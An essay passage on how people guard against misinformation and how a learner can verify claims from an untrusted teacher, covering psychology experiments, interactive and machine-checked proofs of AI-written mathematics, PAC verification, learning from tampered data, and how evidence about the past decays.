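Copying what a neighbour eats is safer than believing what he says about food, because people seldom eat something in order to mislead others. Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) argue in *Epistemic vigilance* that humans depend so heavily on communication that they must have mechanisms for guarding against misinformation. They call these mechanisms epistemic vigilance.

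Sperber and colleagues start their argument by pointing out that other people's interests often overlap with ours but rarely match them exactly, so a speaker will sometimes do best by deceiving us. If hearers believed everything, speakers would lie whenever it served them, and lies would multiply until listening did more harm than good. For example, if a hearer gains one unit from believing a truth and loses three from believing a lie, she should listen only while more than 75% of what she hears is honest. Below that, she would do better to ignore everyone, and speakers would then have no reason to talk. Since people keep talking and listening, something must keep speakers fairly honest. In *Speakers are honest because hearers are vigilant*, Sperber (2013) replies to Kourken Michaelian's doubts by arguing that this is largely the hearers' vigilance.

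The argument makes it hard to believe that humans are completely gullible, but it does not require every hearer to be vigilant. Someone who believes everything can benefit when her more careful neighbours keep speakers honest, much as a snerdwump that copies benefits from those that investigate.

The argument also applies more to lies than to honest mistakes. Sperber and colleagues consider dishonesty the greater problem, and say that whether vigilance about a speaker's competence is worthwhile depends on how much effort it takes and how reliable it is. When a theory is new to the hearer, such vigilance is likely to take a lot of effort and be unreliable.

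The argument also doesn't apply equally to every subject. Most conversation is about matters such as what time dinner is or whether the shop has milk, and a hearer can soon find out whether what they were told was true. Thousands of such remarks could make communication worthwhile even if people were easy to mislead about medicine or history.

Hugo Mercier, who co-wrote the 2010 article, goes further in his book *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), arguing that people err more often by rejecting true claims than by accepting false ones. The lie-detection results fit this when most speakers are honest, since the average judge then rejects truths far more often than she accepts lies. Valiant mentions similar research suggesting that some people reject well-supported scientific theories simply for being counterintuitive.

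Even if Mercier is right about this, people could still be easy to mislead. A patient who refuses a vaccine because a neighbour told her it causes autism has wrongly accepted the neighbour's claim and, as a result, wrongly rejected her doctor's. A count of errors would include one of each kind, even though the neighbour's false claim caused both. People can also direct their vigilance mainly at outsiders. *Epistemic vigilance… and epistemic recklessness* describes a group that does not welcome dissenters and makes it hard even for a neutral observer to attend its officially public meetings. Its members' suspicion protects the group's beliefs from criticism.

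### Which adults children believe

Children have to decide whom to believe before they can judge an argument. Valiant summarises experiments on naming from the psychologist Paul Harris's work. In these experiments, two adults give an unfamiliar object different names in front of a child, and the researchers see which adult the child believes.

Children generally believe a parent or someone else they are close to over a stranger. Up to about age three, they do this even if the familiar adult has already given wrong names to things the child knew. By five, they prefer a less familiar adult who has been more accurate. If both adults are strangers who have been about equally accurate, children more readily believe the one who is culturally closer to them, for example in accent.

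The three-year-olds have some reason to stay loyal. A mother has named hundreds of things correctly at home, so a few mistakes in a laboratory are only weak evidence that she is unreliable. Preferring a familiar accent also makes sense for learning vocabulary, because someone who talks like the neighbours probably knows what the neighbours call things, though accent would be a much worse basis for choosing a doctor.

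By five, then, children can judge adults by their track record rather than trust them blindly, but only because they already know the right names for some of the objects. If both adults had named only unfamiliar objects, a child could not have told which was more accurate. She would have had to rely on familiarity or accent, neither of which she could test.

### Whether understanding means believing

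The psychologist Daniel Gilbert argued in 1991 that people accept every statement as they understand it, and reject it only afterwards if they make the effort. On this view, even adults who already know something about a subject can't reject false claims as they hear them. Gilbert was following the philosopher Spinoza. Descartes had held instead that people can understand a statement while remaining neutral, and decide later whether it is true.

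One can test these views by interrupting people. If Descartes was right, an interrupted person should be unsure what to believe, and might mistake true statements for false ones as often as the reverse. If Spinoza was right, she should believe statements she would otherwise have rejected.

Richter, Schroeder and Wöhrmann (2008), in *You don’t have to believe everything you read*, describe experiments in which Gilbert and his colleagues taught participants invented facts, such as claims about an imaginary animal called a glark. In one experiment, the word "true" or "false" appeared on a screen to show whether each statement was correct. If a tone sounded soon afterwards and participants had to press a key, they later tended to remember false statements as true, but not true ones as false. In another experiment, participants read crime reports in which the colour of the ink showed which sentences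 were false. Those who had to hurry or do a second task later took some of the false sentences for true, and recommended prison terms biased in the direction of those sentences.

These results fit Spinoza's view and are worrying for students, who often have to take notes on one claim while the lecturer moves on to the next. But Richter and colleagues object that nobody knows anything about glarks. A participant who learned that a statement about them was false had no fact to replace it with, and she remembered nothing that conflicted with it.

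Richter and colleagues ran four experiments of their own to test what happens when people do have relevant knowledge. In the first two, participants who had relevant beliefs rejected false statements efficiently, even while doing a second task. The third tested whether people reject false statements without being asked to. In the Stroop effect, people take longer to name the colour of blue ink when it spells the word "red", because they can't help reading the word. Richter and colleagues found a similar effect of truth. False statements interfered with affirmative answers in a task that had nothing to do with what the statements meant. In the fourth experiment, true statements interfered with negative answers. The participants seem to have been checking the statements against what they knew, although the task didn't require it.

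Earlier work points the same way. In one study, people read that Dorothy poured a bucket of water on a bonfire and that the fire grew hotter. They then found it easier to answer whether water extinguishes fire, probably because they had already used that knowledge to make sense of the story. Distrust also seems to bring conflicting ideas to mind. In another study, participants learned to associate a face with false messages. Seeing that face with a word like "hollow" prepared them especially well for its opposite, "full".

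The two sets of experiments conflict less than the theories drawn from them. Richter and colleagues show that people can reject a falsehood quickly if they have relevant knowledge that they are sure of and can easily recall. Gilbert's results show what may happen when people lack such knowledge. A student in the first week of a quantum mechanics course is closer to the second situation.

### Repetition

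People don't always use the knowledge they have. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many people answer "two", although they know it was Noah's ark. *Evaluative Mindsets and the Influence of False Information* (Salovich, 2022) discusses this and other ways false statements affect people who know enough to reject them.

Repetition makes a claim seem more true, which is known as the illusory truth effect. Participants typically read some statements and later rate the truth of a mixture of those statements and new ones. They tend to rate the ones they have seen before as more true. Lisa Fazio and her colleagues reported in 2015 that this happens even when people know that the claim is false. For example, reading that narcolepsy is the term for an inability to sleep may make that claim seem more true even to someone who knows the term is insomnia. One explanation is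 that reading the sentence links "narcolepsy" with sleeplessness in her memory, and this fresh link later comes to mind more easily than the correct word.

The effect is less alarming than it may sound, because a claim can seem more true to readers who still don't believe it. For example, a reader might go from being certain that a claim is false to thinking it is probably false.

Her knowledge can also protect her if something prompts her to use it. In a 2020 study by Nadia Brashier and her colleagues, some participants first judged how interesting each statement was, while others judged whether it was accurate. Those who had judged interest later showed the usual effect. Those who had judged accuracy rated repeated and new statements the same, but only for claims well known to be false. In an earlier study, which used claims that most people would find harder to judge, such as that stone-ground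 flour keeps more nutrients than conventional flour, judging accuracy substantially reduced the effect but didn't remove it.

Schools rely on repetition. A student may hear a theory in a lecture, read it in the textbook and review it before the exam. This helps her remember the theory and may also make it seem more believable, whether or not it is true. She may have gone over it dozens of times before she knows enough to question it.

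### Protection where it is least needed

In nearly all these experiments, the people who resist false claims are those who already know something about the subject and have the least to learn from a teacher.

Suppose a student hears 100 claims in a subject she knows well and 100 in one that is almost new to her, and 10 claims in each set are false. She already knows whether a claim is true or false for 80% of the claims in the first subject and 10% in the second, and these rates are the same for true and false claims. She rejects the claims she knows are false and believes the rest.

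| | Familiar subject | New subject |
|---|---|---|
| False claims she rejects | 8 | 1 |
| False claims she accepts | 2 | 9 |
| True claims she already knew | 72 | 9 |
| True claims she learns | 18 | 81 |
| Share of her new beliefs that are false | 10% | 10% |

In the familiar subject she catches eight of the ten false claims, but she acquires only 20 new beliefs there, and two of them are false. That is the same error rate as in the subject she knows almost nothing about. She catches false claims only on questions she could already answer, so her vigilance does not make her new beliefs more accurate.

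Knowledge usually helps people judge claims beyond the specific facts they have learned. A chemist can reject a false claim about a compound she has never heard of if it breaks a general principle she knows. The more closely a subject's ideas are connected, the more a learner can do this, and the better her new beliefs will be. But a beginner doesn't yet know the principles, and a list of dates or foreign words may have few to learn.

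Valiant's phrase "easy prey" is therefore too strong for people in general. It fits a beginner in a difficult subject, or a citizen hearing about a distant country, much better than it fits a carpenter hearing about wood.

The beginner's best protection may come from the subjects she already knows. If the same teacher taught her both sets of claims, the eight errors she caught in the first would give her a reason to doubt him in the second, just as five-year-olds doubt an adult who misnames familiar things. As with any track record, though, a good one in the first subject would be much weaker evidence that she can trust the claims she can't check.

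## Claims that are cheaper to check than to discover

A beginner who can't judge her teacher can still check some of his hardest claims, because recognising an answer is often much easier than finding one. Suppose he tells her that 1,000,009 is not prime, since it equals 293 × 3,413. If he found this by trying the primes in order, he ruled out 61 of them before reaching 293. She can check it with one multiplication, without knowing whether he is honest or competent.

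The difference is much greater with larger numbers. A laptop can multiply two 300-digit primes in a fraction of a second, but no published method would let ordinary computers recover two well-chosen primes of that size from their product within a human lifetime. Nobody has proved that such a method is impossible.

A written proof can be much easier to check than to find. Mathematicians looked for a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem for more than 350 years before Andrew Wiles found one in 1994. Other experts took months to check his work, and they had found a serious gap in his first version. Mutreja and Shafer (2022) remark in *PAC Verification of Statistical Algorithms* that people sometimes link this difference to creativity, since finding a solution may take inventiveness while verifying a formal proof is "merely rote work".

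In these examples the teacher can show the learner something fairly short. He often can't when he claims that something doesn't exist. To convince a learner that her beliefs are consistent, he can show her a row of the truth table that makes them all true. If he claims that there is no such row, he can't prove it by showing her a single row, and no known kind of written proof is short in every case.

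### Checking by asking questions

A teacher can sometimes support a claim like this by answering questions. In a standard illustration, a colour-blind woman owns two balls that look identical to her, and a friend tells her that one is red and the other green. She takes one in each hand, puts them behind her back, and tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them. Then she shows him the balls again and asks whether she swapped them. If the colours differ, he always knows. If the balls are really the same, he can only guess, so the chance that he bluffs his way through 20 rounds is

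$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{20} = \frac{1}{1{,}048{,}576}$$

or about one in a million.

The test works because he can't predict her coin flips. If he could see her hands in a mirror, he would pass whatever the colours were. He would also pass if both balls were red and one had a small scratch, because the test shows only that he can tell them apart. Her record of the 20 answers wouldn't convince anyone else, since the two of them could have made it up together.

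In the 1980s, Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff gave a general definition of such exchanges, which computer scientists call interactive proofs. A prover tries to convince a verifier that a claim is true. An honest prover can convince the verifier of a true claim, but no prover, however clever, can convince her of a false one except with a small probability.

Adi Shamir completed the proof of IP = PSPACE, a theorem about interactive proofs, in 1990. PSPACE is the class of yes-or-no questions that a computer can settle with an amount of memory that grows polynomially with the length of the question, even if the computation takes longer than the age of the universe. The theorem shows that a verifier with little time and a supply of coin tosses can check the answer to any of these questions by interrogating a powerful prover she doesn't trust.

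Suppose a teacher claims that no row of a truth table with 138 propositions makes all of the learner's beliefs true. She first turns her beliefs into a formula that equals 1 on a row where they are all true and 0 on every other row. His claim then means that the formula's values add up to 0 over the whole table. He tells her what the total would be for any number she put in place of the first proposition, where 1 stands for true and 0 for false. She checks that his totals for 1 and 0 add up to what he claimed. Then she picks a number at random, puts it in place of the proposition, and repeats the process with him on the smaller table that remains. If he lied about the total, he will almost certainly have to lie about the smaller table too. After 138 rounds no propositions are left, so she can work out the formula's value herself and catch him if he is still lying.

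The verifier asks 138 questions about a table too long for Christopher Cherniak's ideal computer to finish. But the honest teacher has to know the total, and every known method of computing it takes an astronomical amount of work in the hardest cases. So the theorem shows how little the verifier needs to do if a sufficiently powerful teacher exists, but for many of these questions such a teacher probably doesn't exist.

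The PCP ("probabilistically checkable proofs") theorem of 1992 shows that an author can rewrite any formal proof, without making it unreasonably long, so that a reader can check it by looking at a small, fixed number of randomly chosen symbols. The reader always accepts a correct proof, and she rejects any supposed proof of a false statement at least half the time. Twenty repetitions reduce her risk of accepting a false statement to one in a million, whether the proof has a thousand lines or a billion.

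Checking a few random lines works poorly for ordinary textbooks. If one line in a thousand is wrong, a reader who checks three random lines has only a 0.3% chance of seeing an error. The rewriting makes such checks effective by spreading the effects of any error over the whole text. Both the rewriting and the protocol for IP = PSPACE require a claim stated in precise symbols, so neither theorem helps a cat owner check a claim about lilies.

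### Mathematics written by a machine

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased AI model. The model had attempted roughly 4,000 problems, and most results took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. If an expert spent one 40-hour week checking each manuscript, she would need 28,880 hours, or about 14 years, to check them all. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* notes that experts typically spend months or years reviewing a major result.

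Checking may therefore now take more work than discovery, if people check by reading. OpenAI had the same problem earlier in the year with a smaller set of proofs for a research-level challenge. It wrote in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that their correctness was hard to establish without expert review.

Lean, a programming language for writing proofs, can make checking a proof easy again. Its checking program accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. When OpenAI released solutions to ten older problems in August 2026, it included Lean versions of all ten. Quartz (2026) reported that they contained no "sorry", the word Lean users write to mark a step they haven't proved. The model translated its own arguments into Lean, according to an OpenAI statement that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics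 Problems*. This doesn't affect the check, because Lean applies the same rules to every proof, whoever wrote it.

About 42% of the main results in the October collection are in Lean, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). If each of the 372 groups of related manuscripts has one main result, about 216 of these results still depend on human readers to check them. The day after the release, OpenAI revised 14 manuscripts and withdrew three others because of a sign error in a proof. Lean would have rejected a step that depended on a wrong sign.

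But Lean can't check whether a statement is the one its author meant to prove. For example, mathematicians have long conjectured that there are infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. One way to write this formally is that for every number n, there is a prime p greater than n such that p + 2 is also prime. If the author forgets the words "greater than n", the statement has a one-line proof, because p can always be 3. Lean would correctly accept that proof, since the statement is true. Someone who knows the subject has to notice that it is the wrong statement.

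Arkolith's *OpenAI Astra Puts AI Math Claims on a Proof Clock* raises this issue about the August results, for which experts still had to validate the translation into code. Checking a translation is usually much less work than checking a long proof, because only the statement and the definitions it relies on matter, though how much less depends on the subject. A student can probably check the statement about primes after an hour's instruction. For the free group factor problem, an open question that OpenAI says its model resolved, she would first have to learn a good deal of operator algebra from teachers. With Lean, she doesn't have to trust the author's reasoning, but she still has to trust the software, the axioms, and someone's account of what the theorem means.

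### Checking what someone learned from data

Claims about the world, such as that lilies poison cats, can't be proved from axioms. The teacher's advantage with these claims is usually that he has seen more cases. In *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning*, Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues (2020) ask whether a learner can check a rule the teacher found with much less data than she would need to find it herself. They call this PAC verification, after Leslie Valiant's model of learning from examples.

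In the simplest version, the prover and the verifier each draw random cases from the same population. He proposes a rule h, and they may exchange messages. Let L(h) be the share of cases that h gets wrong, and L(H) the lowest error that any rule in some agreed class H can achieve. The verifier wants a rule that satisfies

$$L(h) \le L(H) + \varepsilon$$

An honest prover must be able to get the verifier to accept a good enough rule with probability at least 1 − δ. Whatever a dishonest prover does, the verifier must, with the same probability, either reject or end up with a good enough rule. This must hold even if the dishonest prover has unlimited computing power and knows everything about the population.

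If the class contains a perfect rule, L(H) is zero and the verifier needs almost nothing from him beyond the rule itself. She can test it on her own cases, and the 299 checks that ruled out a 1% error rate for the hiker's moss rule are enough for any other rule, however complicated. The number of cases needed to *learn* a rule grows with the class's VC dimension d, the largest number of cases that the class's rules can label in every possible way. Since d has no upper limit, learning a rule can take arbitrarily many more cases than checking it.

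Usually no perfect rule exists, so testing a rule isn't enough to show whether it is the best one available. Suppose a laboratory tells a doctor that patients whose blood test reads above 50 have a certain disease. She tries this on her own patients and finds it wrong for 30% of them. That error rate alone doesn't show whether the laboratory chose a bad cutoff or every cutoff would do badly.

The laboratory can help the doctor by claiming that 15% of patients are ill but have readings below 40, and that another 15% are healthy but have readings above 60. Any cutoff low enough to catch someone in the ill group would wrongly flag everyone in the healthy group, and any higher cutoff would miss everyone in the ill group. Every cutoff is therefore wrong for at least 15% of patients, so the laboratory's cutoff is wrong at most twice as often as the best one. She can estimate each percentage to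 within three points from about 550 patients, without trying any other cutoff.

With one cutoff this saves little, since finding a good one also takes only a modest sample. Goldwasser and colleagues show that the saving appears when a rule consists of d separate cutoffs, such as one for each of d groups of patients. Learning such a rule takes about d cases, but checking it takes only about √d. With 10,000 groups, that means roughly 10,000 cases to learn the rule and 100 to check it, ignoring constants and logarithms. The verifier needs fewer cases because she only tests whether the overall pattern of errors matches the one the prover declared, without estimating the errors in each group. The guarantee is still that the rule is at most about twice as bad as the best one.

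A verifier can also check a claim using data that is easier to get than the data needed to discover it. Some rules seem practically impossible to learn from random cases but are easy to learn by choosing cases and asking how they come out, roughly as an experimenter does. In one protocol, only the prover can ask about chosen cases. The verifier tells him which ones to ask about and includes some whose answers she already knows from her own random sample. He can't tell which ones she knows, so he risks getting caught each time he lies.

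For other classes, checking a claim takes almost as many cases as discovering it. Suppose a bookseller has a long list of plans for reducing her stock, each dropping a different half of the titles, and a consultant says that one plan would lose her the fewest sales. To check this, she has to know a lot about which titles sell. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that for some classes with this structure, she needs about as many cases as she would to choose a plan herself, and extra knowledge on the consultant's part doesn't reduce the number.

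Mutreja and Shafer also found that a verifier who assumes nothing about the population needs at least about √d cases for every class of dimension d. A task that takes a million cases to learn might then take a thousand to check, but it could never take just 20, the number of rounds that was enough for the coloured balls.

One obstacle is that the prover has to be available to answer each verifier's questions. Ngo and Kim (2026), in *Publicly-Verifiable Certificates for Statistical Algorithms*, avoid this for a large family of learning methods in which the learner asks a series of questions about the data, choosing each one based on earlier answers. Because the questions depend on earlier answers, a learner who asks k of them needs about √k cases to avoid being misled by chance patterns in her sample. The prover publishes his rule together with the answers he got. Anyone can then reconstruct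 the list of questions in advance and check the answers in one batch, which takes about log k cases. For a million questions, √k is 1,000 and the natural logarithm of k is about 14, though both have to be multiplied by a factor that depends on the precision required.

If the certificate passes on the user's own data, the rule is very probably valid for her patients, even if the prover trained it on quite different people. The method saves her data but not computing time, since she has to repeat roughly the same calculation as the prover. It also doesn't get around Mutreja and Shafer's limit. Ngo and Kim show that checking a rule against the best in a class of dimension d can take about 2 to the power √d questions, and the logarithm of that number is √d again.

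### When some of the examples are planted

PAC verification lets the doctor distrust the laboratory, but not her own patients' records. If someone has tampered with those, she may accept a bad rule. Valiant began studying learning from maliciously altered examples in 1985, and suggested that it might be possible "only feasible with very low error rates". Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, turned this into a theorem. Under very weak conditions on the class of rules, no method can guarantee an error below e once the share of planted examples reaches

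$$\frac{e}{1+e}$$

For a 10% error target, this is 1/11, or about 9%. The limit applies to any learner, no matter how fast she thinks or how many examples she sees.

The proof uses two situations that a learner cannot tell apart. Suppose she wants to misclassify fewer than 10% of edible mushrooms and fewer than 10% of poisonous ones. A forager shows her a basket of 110 mushrooms he calls edible (90 white, 10 red and 10 blue) and a basket of 110 he calls poisonous (90 black, 10 red and 10 blue). She knows that an enemy planted ten mushrooms in each basket. Red mushrooms may be edible and blue ones poisonous, in which case the enemy put the blue ones in the edible basket and the red ones in the poisonous basket. The reverse may also be true, and it would produce the same two baskets. If she chooses the wrong possibility, she misclassifies 10 of the 100 genuine edible mushrooms and 10 of the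 100 genuine poisonous ones, which misses her target. Larger baskets with the same proportions would not help her choose.

A careless forager does a learner much less harm than an enemy does, and ten deliberate lies can be worse for her than forty honest mistakes. If the careless forager has a 40% chance of putting each mushroom in the wrong basket, independently of the others, then after about 70 red ones the learner has about a 95% chance of finding most of them in the right basket. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) restates the general result that many learning methods can be adapted to cope with random mislabelling at any rate below one half.

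Even below the limit, learning becomes expensive as the planted share approaches it. According to *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound*, the number of examples needed is at least of the order of

$$\frac{e}{\Delta^2} + \frac{d}{\Delta}$$

where Δ is the distance from the limit. With a 10% error target, going from 8% planted examples to 9% makes Δ twelve times smaller, which multiplies the first term by 144 and the second by 12.

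A learner who sees only one kind of example can tolerate far fewer planted examples. Kearns and Li's result covers rules that list required features, such as "edible if it is pale, has gills and grows on wood". With 21 possible features and a 10% error target, they show that a learner who sees only examples of edible mushrooms can tolerate fewer than 0.5% planted ones. A teacher who never shows counterexamples therefore leaves her much more exposed to planted examples, even if he means well.

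These limits apply to a learner who must settle on one answer and has only the doubtful examples. Moses Charikar, Jacob Steinhardt and Gregory Valiant relax both conditions in *Learning from Untrusted Data* (2016) and find that accurate learning is then often possible even if most of the data are false.

Suppose 1,000 people report the annual rainfall in a valley and only 200 of them are honest. The honest reports cluster around 80 centimetres. The liars could form four more clusters of 200, around 20, 50, 110 and 140. The learner can't tell which cluster is honest, but she can list five answers and be fairly sure that one is right. Liars who stay close to 80 centimetres can shift that answer only slightly, and those who go further away form separate clusters. Researchers have proved similar results for problems with many quantities at once, where nobody could pick out the clusters by eye.

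The learner can then use a little trustworthy data to choose between the answers on the list. In the valley, one year with her own rain gauge would probably be enough. If the list contained five rules, one always right and the others wrong in at least half of all cases, seven trusted cases would eliminate all four bad ones with a probability of about 97%. In the mushroom example, reliable knowledge about a single red mushroom would be enough. A learner with little time can therefore use untrusted reports to narrow down the possibilities and save her own checking for the last step. But she has to be sure about those few cases, and an enemy who knew which ones she relied on would try to corrupt them first.

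### Advice from a stranger

In all the methods so far, the learner at least understands what the teacher says. Brendan Juba and Madhu Sudan asked what she could gain from someone whose language she doesn't know. Suppose she has a safe with a 12-digit combination, and a stranger who knows it writes it down using unfamiliar signs for the ten digits. There are 3,628,800 ways to match ten signs to ten digits. If she tries one a minute, she will open the safe within seven years, compared with almost two million years for trying every combination. She can check each guess by trying the door, so she doesn't have to trust him or learn his language beforehand.

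Juba and Sudan (2007) prove something similar for computational problems. A weak user can solve any problem in PSPACE by trying one interpretation after another of the messages from a powerful, helpful server, because an interactive proof lets her recognise a correct answer. If the server is unhelpful, she may get no answer, but she will very rarely accept a wrong one. *Semantic Communication* (2009), a set of slides by Sudan, adds that she cannot solve problems outside PSPACE through this kind of communication, because she would have no way to recognise the right answer.

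*Universal Semantic Communication II* (2009) extended the idea from computing to goals in general, and argued that two parties can communicate without a common language if their goals are verifiable and compatible. The learner must be able to tell whether she is making progress, as a patient can with advice about a rash but not with advice about living longer. Compatible goals matter too, because the safe's owner can see that it is open but not whether the stranger plans to come back and steal the contents.

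Trying interpretations one by one can be very slow, as the seven years suggest. In *Efficient Semantic Communication via Compatible Beliefs*, Juba and Sudan (2010) acknowledge that inefficiency is a main criticism of their earlier work. A learner who already has a good idea of how her adviser is likely to express himself can start with the most promising interpretations. Human pupils get that head start mostly from a shared language, which they also learned from others.

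### What the learner still has to trust

A learner can use these methods even with a teacher she distrusts completely, which skill in choosing teachers would not allow. But each method requires her to have something else she can rely on.

| Method | What she must be able to rely on | If she can't |
|---|---|---|
| Interactive and machine-checked proofs | A formal statement that says what she means | She gets a correct proof of the wrong claim |
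| PAC verification | Honest random cases of her own | She may accept a rule that fits only the tampered cases |
| Sorting mostly false data | A few cases she knows to be true | She has a list of answers and can't choose |
| Advice from a stranger | A sign of success that she can observe | She can't tell good advice from bad |

These resources are much smaller than the body of knowledge they help her check, so the theory gives good reason to think that a learner can narrow the verification gap. It also answers part of Valiant's claim that the gap is fundamentally difficult to overcome, because a theory that is hard to discover is not necessarily hard to check.

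But few of the 7,300 claims a student is taught each year come in a form these methods can use. Her history textbook contains no formal statements, and she can't check its account of the French Revolution by random sampling, because the event happened only once. Even for the physics course, someone would have to devise the protocol, and a teacher would have to take the time to answer her questions. A citizen who hears about a distant event has no proof to check, no sample of his own, and no way to test the report by seeing whether something works.

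## Claims that no learner can verify

A citizen who can't test the news from abroad could have gone there to see for himself, given enough time and money. Similar effort might not make anyone certain about Valiant's example, a centuries-old event that forms part of a belief system. Whether this makes part of the verification gap "unbridgeable", as he puts it, depends on what "cannot verify" means.

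### Three meanings of "cannot verify"

Sometimes "cannot verify" means that a learner cannot be certain. A vet who has treated two hundred cats for lily poisoning has excellent evidence that lilies are dangerous, but something else in the bouquets could conceivably have made them all ill. In this sense people can verify almost nothing outside mathematics, and even a mathematician can overlook a mistake in a proof.

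Sometimes no learner can verify a claim because the evidence would cost more than anyone can pay. Carol Cleland (2002), in *Methodological and Epistemic Differences between Historical Science and Experimental Science*, describes a whole profession in this position. In 1976 the Viking landers added a radioactively labelled nutrient to Martian soil, and the soil gave off radioactive carbon dioxide, as soil containing microbes would. Heating a sample to 160°C for three hours stopped the reaction, which also pointed to life. But a second dose of nutrient produced no new burst of gas, though microbes should have produced one. Nobody had foreseen this, and the landers couldn't perform new experiments to explain it. When Cleland wrote, two of the original investigators still believed they had found life, while most scientists suspected that a chemical in the soil had caused the reaction. An expedition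 with the right equipment could probably settle the matter.

Finally, it can mean that no evidence distinguishes a true claim from a false one. If H is the claim, then for every piece of evidence E that the learner could obtain,

$$P(E \mid H) = P(E \mid \neg H)$$

*A second look at the colors of the dinosaurs* (Turner, 2015) distinguishes two ways rival claims can be equivalent. They are weakly equivalent if all the evidence available today supports them equally, and strongly equivalent if all the evidence that will ever be available does.

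Only strong equivalence would make the gap impossible to close with any amount of money or ingenuity. Valiant's stated reason, the lack of certainty, is much weaker, because a learner can be uncertain about an event and still have very good evidence for it. His example therefore supports calling the gap "unbridgeable" only if some past events have left no usable evidence.

### How a trace of the past fades

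Suppose a village has a story about whether its founder came from the north or the south. Each year there is a 1% chance that the story switches to the other version, because someone influential misremembers it, and it can switch back in the same way. After n years the story is right if it has switched an even number of times. The probability of that is

$$P(\text{right after } n \text{ years}) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 + 0.98^{\,n}\right)$$

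where 0.98 is 1 minus twice the yearly chance of a switch. After 100 years the probability is about 0.57, and after 300 years it is 0.501, barely better than a coin toss. The villagers may tell the story as confidently as ever.

In *Time and Knowability in Evolutionary Processes*, Sober and Steel (2013) measure such evidence by its likelihood ratio. For the village story, this is the chance that the villagers would say "north" if the founder came from the north, divided by the chance that they would say it if he came from the south. Sober and Steel mention a convention that counts a ratio of 8 or more as strong evidence. The story's ratio drops below 8 after 13 years.

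This kind of decay is common. A theorem that Sober and Steel use covers any system that moves at random between a finite number of states, provided that the chances of each move stay the same over time, the next state depends only on the present one, the system can eventually get from any state to any other, and it can also stay where it is. The information that the present state of such a system gives about its past shrinks exponentially over time, reaching zero only in the limit. If north and south were equally likely at first, the village story carries one bit of information at the start (the answer to one evenly balanced yes-or-no question), about 0.013 bits after a century and 0.000004 bits after three.

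By a second theorem, the data processing inequality, a chain of reports can lose information about the original event but never gain any. A scholar who writes down the village story after 50 years can't improve on the villagers' version, which by then has a 68% chance of being right. But if nobody alters his book, the chance stays at 68% for as long as people can read it. The age of an event therefore matters less than what has happened to its traces.

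Sober and Steel also describe exceptions in both directions, with some processes never losing all the information about their starting point and others losing all of it in a finite time. As an example of the first kind, suppose each animal in a population has trait A or trait B, and the mix drifts at random without mutation. Eventually all the animals have the same trait, and nothing changes after that. A population in which every animal has A is 20 times as probable if they all started with A as if only 5% did, however long ago that was. Turner illustrates lost information with an example from Elliott Sober, in which a ball released anywhere on the rim of a bowl comes to rest at the bottom, so its final position doesn't show where it started.

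Natural selection can erase evidence of a population's starting mix of traits. If one trait is a great advantage, it will probably take over from almost any starting mix, so finding it everywhere is poor evidence of what the mix was. Similarly, when court chronicles credit every king with victories, a recorded victory is poor evidence that the king won.

### Many traces, and none

Cleland is more hopeful about the past because most events leave many traces. A burglar who wants to hide a crime has to get rid of footprints, fingerprints, flakes of skin and disturbed dust, and removing one of these does nothing about the others. A detective can infer from a few of the pieces of glass that a window broke. The philosopher David Lewis called this the asymmetry of overdetermination. An event's effects are usually more than enough to infer that it happened, while a single cause is seldom enough to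 guarantee its effects.

Several weak traces can together be strong evidence. After 100 years, one story like the village's has a likelihood ratio of only 1.3. If 20 villages had independently preserved the story and all said "north", the stories' combined ratio would be about 208. A learner who had given "north" a 1% chance beforehand would give it 68% after hearing them all.

But if each story has a 57% chance of being right, the chance that all 20 are right is about one in 87,000, so a historian who found them all in agreement should suspect that the villages had copied one another. More typically, 11 stories would be right and 9 wrong, which gives odds of less than 2 to 1. The last column of the table shows roughly how many independent stories she would need to expect odds of 200 to 1.

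| Age in years | Chance that one story is right | Odds if 20 independent stories agree | Stories needed to expect odds of 200 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.68 | 4 million to 1 | 19 |
| 100 | 0.57 | 208 to 1 | 150 |
| 200 | 0.509 | 2 to 1 | 8,600 |
| 300 | 0.501 | 1.1 to 1 | 487,000 |

Enough traces can make up for any decay short of total loss, but each further century multiplies the number the learner needs by about 57. Similarly, Sober and Steel argue that scientists may be able to infer more about an ancient ancestor with a hundred living descendants than about a recent one with two.

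Real traces don't all fade at the same rate, which helps Cleland's case. In 1980 Luis and Walter Alvarez reported that a thin layer of rock from the end of the dinosaurs' time contained about 10 parts per billion of the metal iridium, when the normal level is about 0.3. Only volcanoes or an asteroid could plausibly have put that much iridium there. Geologists then found quartz in the layer with a kind of shock damage known only from asteroid craters and nuclear explosion sites. Later they found a crater of the right age in Mexico, although most of them had accepted that the Earth's own activity might have destroyed it. The case for the asteroid didn't depend on any one of these traces, which had lasted 65 million years.

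Cleland grants that traces of an event may disappear altogether, and that the traces scientists find never establish conclusively that it happened. But she thinks nobody can rule out finding decisive evidence later.

In *Local Underdetermination in Historical Science* (2005), Turner objected that an event can leave plenty of traces while scientists still lack the evidence to choose between rival accounts of it. His example was the colour of dinosaurs, which he predicted people would probably never know. His prediction failed within a few years. Jakob Vinther, then a graduate student, examined fossil feathers under an electron microscope and saw millions of sausage-shaped structures, which he took to be melanosomes, the tiny bodies that contain pigment. According to Scientific American's *Fossil Pigments Reveal the True Colors of Dinosaurs*, Vinther's supervisor replied that he and others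 had been finding these structures for decades and had identified them as bacteria. Melanosomes for different pigments have different shapes, and in 2010 researchers concluded that one small dinosaur had reddish-brown stripes on its tail. Disagreements continue, as the title of The Scientist's *Debate on Dinosaur Colors Persists After 15 Years* indicates. But scientists had the evidence all along, so the rival claims about colour were only weakly equivalent.

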